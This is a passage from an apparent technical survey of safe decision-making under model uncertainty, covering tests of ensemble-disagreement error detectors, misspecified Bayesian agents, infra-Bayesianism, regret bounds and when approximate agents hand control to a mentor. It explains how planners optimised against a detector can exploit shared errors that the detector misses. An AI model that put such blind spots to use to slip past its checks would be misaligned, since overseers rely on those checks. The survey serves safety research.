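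Monteiro and colleagues add two scores, the information gain and the average randomness of the 100 predictions. The sum equals the entropy of the average prediction, so it can be high either because the network doesn't know which action is best or because several actions are equally good. If two routes are equally good and every version of the network gives each a probability of one half, the information gain is 0 but the sum is 0.69 nats. An agent with a threshold below 0.69 would ask for help even though either route would do.

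Asking for help did not improve the agent's results on new maps of the size it had trained on. The unaided agent earned 0.79 on the largest maps, and help from one of the smaller language models lowered this to 0.71. In tests that required the agent to transfer what it had learned, the agent and its helper together reached 0.95. The best threshold for asking depended on the quality of the help as well as the agent's ignorance. Mid-sized language models interfered unless the threshold was above 0.9, while on one map size the largest model did well with a threshold of 0.12, at which the agent asked at nearly every step.

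### What a test of a detector has to measure

Higher rewards are weak evidence that a detector works, because a penalty can improve an agent's results just by keeping the agent close to its data. A direct test compares the ensemble's prediction with what actually happens, as Lu and colleagues did by replaying imagined runs in the simulator. Only this kind of test can measure the shared error b, because comparing members with each other cannot reveal it.

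The test cases should come from a planner optimized against the detector. Penalizing disagreement favors plans that exploit mistakes on which the networks agree. Lu and colleagues used policies that exploited the model, but trained them without this penalty, so a detector that does well against those policies may do much worse against the planner it will be used with.

Testers also have to count the dangerous errors that the detector misses at the threshold the agent will use, because a correlation can hide them. Suppose a score ranks 10,000 errors correctly, except that it gives the ten worst the lowest scores. Its rank correlation is still 0.994. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one dangerous error in a thousand, testers would need to try it on about 3,000 independent dangerous errors without a miss. Thousands of steps from a few runs don't count as thousands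 of independent cases, which is why Vakalis calculated the uncertainty from whole groups of runs.

The errors measured should be in quantities that matter, such as a policy's value or the probability of harm. The LeWorldModel networks predicted the general change in features well but the change in speed very badly, so they would have passed a test based on features alone. False alarms also matter, since on Hopper the agent performed worse with the strictest threshold than with no detector.

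Finally, the testers should choose the score and the threshold before they see the test cases, and they should include tasks and models that they didn't use to make that choice. Vakalis's correction looked like an improvement until it was tested this way.

In practice, all of this requires a simulator, where the robot can make dangerous mistakes safely. Without one, the robot can check its detector only against its own past crossings, which come from familiar conditions where disagreement is already most reliable. Even a simulator can't show that the networks overlook hidden vehicles if it leaves those vehicles out.

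## What happens if no candidate model is right?

Many of the guarantees above assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of the candidates. For an agent in the physical world, this is almost never the case. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) points out that an agent can't hold a complete model of something more complex than itself, and the world includes the agent. Other agents cause a similar problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice's candidates don't include the strategy she is trying to learn.

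### Agreement on the wrong answer

Bengio and colleagues note that if the observations are independent draws and no candidate model is right, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The KL divergence is an average over the data, so the closest candidate can still be badly wrong about something that rarely appears in the data.

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots has crossed a certain type of bridge thousands of times, carrying a heavy load on one crossing in 1,000. A robot falls with probability 0.01 if its load is light and 0.5 if it is heavy. Candidate models P, Q and R leave out the load, while S includes it.

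| | Risk with a light load | Risk with a heavy load | KL divergence from the truth, in nats per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| P | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0016 |
| Q | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0044 |
| R | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.0103 |
| S | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0031 |

Suppose the agent has only P, Q and R. Their predictions for a heavy crossing differ by at most 0.02, and all three are too low by at least 0.47. A guardrail with a harm limit of 0.05 allows the crossing whether it uses the average or the worst candidate. An agent that asks for help when its candidates disagree won't ask. More data makes things slightly worse, because the posterior moves towards P, which predicts the lowest risk for heavy loads.

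Adding S to the list helps only for a while. S is exactly right about heavy loads but overstates the risk of light ones by one percentage point, and 999 crossings in 1,000 are light, so P fits the data better. On average, the odds of P against S grow from even to 1000 to 1 over about 4,600 crossings. An agent with a cutoff α of 0.001 then drops S, the only candidate that predicts the danger of heavy loads. If the fleet then takes on a job with only heavy loads, half of its crossings will end in the river.

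When the data are not independent draws, the posterior may never settle. Gelb gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, while the coin actually lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times, tails eight times and so on. The agent's forecast for heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run.

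An agent with low regret in every candidate environment can also do badly when the real environment is not among them. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, considers an agent that predicts a sequence of bits and whose candidate environments are all the finite-state machines. The real sequence has a 0 at every position divisible by a square number above 1, and a 1 everywhere else. No finite-state machine is likely to produce this sequence for long. A policy could therefore include the rule "if the bits so far match this sequence, guess the next one wrong" and still have low regret in every candidate environment. In the real environment it would guess every bit wrong, even though every fourth bit is 0, which is an easy pattern to learn. Matolcsi grants that the example is contrived, since nobody has a reason to build such a policy,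 but it shows that the guarantee does not cover environments outside the candidate list.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

*Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of agents for this situation. Vanessa Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel and discussed it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A hypothesis in this theory doesn't have to describe the whole environment. For each action, it gives a set of probability distributions over the results. The hypothesis is true if the results always follow some distribution in the set, even if it's a different one each time. A short hypothesis can therefore be true of a world far too complex for the agent to model, and several hypotheses can be true at once.

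For the robots, one such hypothesis is "with a light load, the risk of a fall is at most 2%, and the ferry is always worth 0.6". It doesn't cover crossing the bridge with a heavy load. This hypothesis is true, although P, Q, R and S are all false. If a safe crossing is worth 1 and a fall 0, the worst-case value of crossing the bridge is 0.98 with a light load and 0 with a heavy one. An agent that relies on this hypothesis therefore sends light loads over the bridge and heavy loads by ferry.

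Within a hypothesis, the agent plans for the worst case, as under the maxmin rule. But it also has to learn which hypotheses are true. Its regret after T rounds is

T × (the best worst-case value under the true hypothesis) − (the total reward it expects to earn).

The agent tries to keep its regret low whichever hypothesis on its list is true. In Matolcsi's example, one hypothesis might be that every fourth bit is 0, with the other bits left open. Under this hypothesis, guessing 0 every time is right on at least a quarter of the bits, so an agent with low regret must eventually be right nearly that often. Matolcsi is only moderately satisfied with this, because the agent might reach the required score on other bits and still guess the fourth ones wrong. A counterargument in the comments on Matolcsi's *a very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism* is that a wrong guess on one bit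 could make others easier to predict, so the guarantee should be about the total score.

A set of distributions can also cover another agent's behaviour. In an example of Gelb's, Bob can bet on the answer to one of two yes-or-no questions. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and he gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong. A predictor, Omega, chooses the question, and it picks one Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would have been right about both, a quarter of the time, and loses about 48 cents per bet on average. He expects to profit because he assumes that Omega's choice has nothing to do with whether he is right. An infra-Bayesian agent that makes no assumption about how Omega chooses calculates a negative worst-case value for betting, so it refuses.

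The theory also changes how the agent updates. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the agent removes from each distribution the outcomes it has ruled out, but adds a constant for the value its plan would have earned in them. In Epstein and Schneider's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, a maxmin agent changed its bet when it learned that the ball was not green. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts what each bet would have won on a green ball. The bet on blue or green stays at 60/90 under every distribution, and the bet on red or green stays at 45/90 in the worst case, so the agent keeps its original bet.

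### How well can such an agent learn?

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves regret bounds for this kind of learning, including one for robust MDPs that restart after each episode. If the total reward in an episode is scaled to about 1, regret over T episodes grows at most as H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000. With ten steps, ten states and five actions, the new bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 500,000 episodes.

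The method forecasts with a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits on average if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. The bettors' total wealth never changes, so the bettor for a true hypothesis can't profit for long, and the forecasts must soon agree with that hypothesis. With 1,000 hypotheses, there is a 95% probability that the squared errors relative to a true one add up to at most 10.6, however long the agent runs.

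A forecast can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, a forecast that an action will earn 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis that it earns at least 0.7, even if the action always earns 0.8. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the market overestimates rewards.

This algorithm is too slow to run on large problems. Kosoy and Pathak have since found one that runs in polynomial time, with regret of about √T, for a special case in which linear equations connect the action to the average result. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard.

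### Objections to infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability but still requires at least one useful hypothesis on the agent's list to be true. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it isn't useful because it guarantees only the worst possible value. Matolcsi doubts that anyone knows how detailed the hypotheses must be to cover the real world. Suppose an agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and then several good things happen that none of its hypotheses explains. This situation is nearly impossible under its hypotheses, so its low regret under them no longer rules out touching the stove. Adding hypotheses that limit how bad everything else can be on average raises the problem of what period to average over. If the period is fixed, longer and longer runs of good and bad luck can refute every such hypothesis. If the period is the agent's whole life, the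 agent may have to spend much of that life testing them.

The theory also offers no protection against traps, as Matolcsi stresses. A complete environment is a special case of a hypothesis, so the heaven and hell pair is still impossible to learn. The learning methods can even lead an agent into danger. Suppose the robots' list also includes the false hypothesis that the risk is at most 2% with any load. If that were true, a heavy crossing would yield at least 0.98 on average, compared with 0.6 for the ferry. To keep its regret low in case the hypothesis is true, the agent has to try heavy crossings until enough robots have fallen to refute it, which a fleet can survive but a single robot may not.

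Appel and Kosoy respond to another common complaint, that planning for the worst case is too pessimistic, by arguing that a low-regret agent also benefits from a favourable environment. If several hypotheses are true, the agent earns at least about as much reward as the most favourable one guarantees. But it may not exploit favourable conditions that none of its hypotheses describes.

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured this drawback. The agent chose between two arms with reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the better arm also had a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better, but not to whether the world was risky.

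| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret equalled the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The true environment was always among the candidates, so the experiment tested the effect of a wrong prior, not of a missing model.

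Matolcsi also objected in 2023 that the theory had produced few results of interest to people outside it. The reply in the comments was that results on simple bandits are steps towards bounds for more general agents. Regret bounds proved since then support that reply, but they still cover only small problems or problems with restarts.

### When the agent has only an approximation

Even if one of an agent's candidate models is right, the agent may be unable to average over them. Averaging over all computable environments is impossible, and even a shorter list of models can take too much computation. In practice, the agent would train a network to imitate the ideal average and plan with that network. Suwandi studies how much the network's errors can affect the agent's decisions.

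The training error η is the number of extra bits of log loss that the network has per episode, compared with the ideal average, on data from the policy used in training. A new policy may visit different situations. For each history and action, Suwandi divides the probability that the new policy gets there by the probability that the training policy did. A branch is poorly covered if this ratio exceeds a chosen limit c. If δ is the chance that the new policy enters a poorly covered branch, and returns lie between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of the policy's value differs from the ideal one by at most

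δ + √((ln 2) · c · η/2).

With c = 10, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.02, this is 0.02 + 0.059, or about 0.08.

The proof uses a third model, which follows the ideal average until the agent first enters a poorly covered branch and follows the network from then on. It differs from the ideal average only in episodes that enter such a branch, which accounts for δ. It differs from the network only in well-covered branches. Well-covered branches are at most c times as common as in training, so the KL divergence there is at most cη, and Pinsker's inequality then gives the square root.

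Neither term can be dropped. A network can have zero training error and still be completely wrong about an action that never occurred in training. If the new policy takes that action with probability q, the value can be off by q. Raising c to 100 may reduce δ, but it increases the second term from 0.059 to 0.19.

This bound applies to the ideal average over all candidates. In a single environment with prior w, the extra squared prediction error can be of order η/w, as Li and Teng found, and Suwandi shows that rare actions can multiply it. Suppose an environment has a prior of one in a million and is identified by an opening sequence that is equally rare under the average. After that sequence, the training policy takes a certain action in only 1% of episodes, but the new policy always takes it. Training reaches that branch once in 100 million episodes, so each completely uninformed prediction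 there adds at most a hundred-millionth of a bit to the training error. With η = 0.01, the network can make a million such predictions in a row.

Suwandi proves that infinitely many computable environments allow errors of this order, even if the network's predictions must also be computable. But the two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. If the rare environment looks like all the others until the last prediction the agent needs, its low prior adds nothing to the bound.

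### Handing over with an approximate model

A learned agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would if it adds a margin of (L + 1)b to its threshold θ, where −L is the worst return and b is an upper bound on the trajectory error of every policy it considers. Without the margin, its decision is guaranteed to match the ideal agent's only if the ideal return differs from θ by more than (L + 1)b plus any error in its search for the best policy.

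This margin can severely restrict an agent like Golden Handcuffs, which allows for very large losses. With L = 999 and b = 0.08, the margin is 80. The highest possible return is 1, so an agent with θ = −1 would hand over at every step. For the agent to ever act on its own, b must be below 0.002. With c = 10 and no poorly covered branches, that requires a training error of about a millionth of a bit per episode.

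The margin also has to grow after unusual events. If a history occurred in one training episode in 1,000, the error from that point on can be up to 1,000 times the average error per episode. If that average is 0.001 bits, the error after that history can reach one bit, which is enough to make a value estimate wrong by 0.5.

Handing over at the right moments doesn't ensure that an agent acts safely in between. In Suwandi's example, two actions are tied, and neither the ideal agent nor the learned one hands over. If the learned agent's network overrates one action by just 0.01, a training error of only 0.00014 bits, the tie breaks and the agent fails in an environment where the ideal one succeeds. A proof that the ideal agent never causes some event therefore doesn't extend to a learned agent, even one that hands over at exactly the same moments. Suwandi notes that this is not a counterexample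 to Golden Handcuffs itself, but an approximate version would need a separate guarantee for its actions between handovers.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to add a catch-all candidate that predicts at random. A candidate that gives every crossing a 50% chance of a fall happens to be right about heavy loads, but it is so wrong about light ones that the odds against it pass 1000 to 1 after about 11 crossings. Matolcsi finds that a random candidate does provide a limited guarantee. If every candidate's observations are independent of the agent's actions, a Bayes-optimal agent with a random candidate never takes an action that is worse than some other action whatever it observes. The guarantee no longer holds once the list includes environments that respond to the agent.

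A catch-all hypothesis that permits anything is never ruled out, since no observation contradicts it. It doesn't harm an infra-Bayesian learner, which can still benefit from more informative hypotheses. But a maxmin agent that keeps it in the plausible set gives every action a worst-case value of 0, and would always hand over control.

The agent can also test whether its best candidate fits the data. Suppose it checks heavy crossings separately and finds two falls in four. If P were true, the probability of two or more falls would be only about 1 in 1,700. The agent would discover this after about 4,000 crossings, having lost two robots. If it checked only the overall rate of falls, it would need about 165,000 crossings before the gap between the true rate of 1.05% and P's 1% reached two standard errors. The test therefore works well only if somebody thinks of separating the crossings by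 load. But an agent that tried 1,700 ways of dividing the data could expect about one false alarm even if P were right. Nor can any test detect an error about an action that nobody has taken.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm tests each hypothesis and drops it if its accumulated disagreement with the forecasts exceeds a bound that a true hypothesis would very probably stay within. If no hypothesis were left, the agent would have good evidence that its list was inadequate, and could call a mentor.

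A third remedy is to widen the set of candidates. Appel and Kosoy replace a model with a "fattened" one, which contains every distribution within a small distance ε of it. This adds 8Tε² to their bound on accumulated prediction error over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is 8 if ε is 0.001 and 800 if it is 0.01. Kosoy and Pathak's simplest algorithm repeats an action many times, averages the results and widens its set only if the average doesn't fit. This keeps the set small, but the agent must encounter the unexpected results first. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) instead infers a set of distributions from several training sets, for example from different places, and proves error bounds both with and without realizability. A danger absent from all those places may still lie outside the set.

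Small extensions protect against small errors. To include the true risk of a heavy crossing, the agent would have to widen P's prediction by 0.49. If it did this for every crossing, the predictions would include a 50% risk for light loads too, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.05 would block every crossing. The agent could use wide sets only where it has little data, but then it must decide which crossings count as similar. If it treats all crossings alike, thousands of light ones make it confident about heavy ones. If it separates them by every combination of 20 yes-or-no features, there are over a million cases, most of which will have no data, so the agent will have to ask for help almost everywhere.
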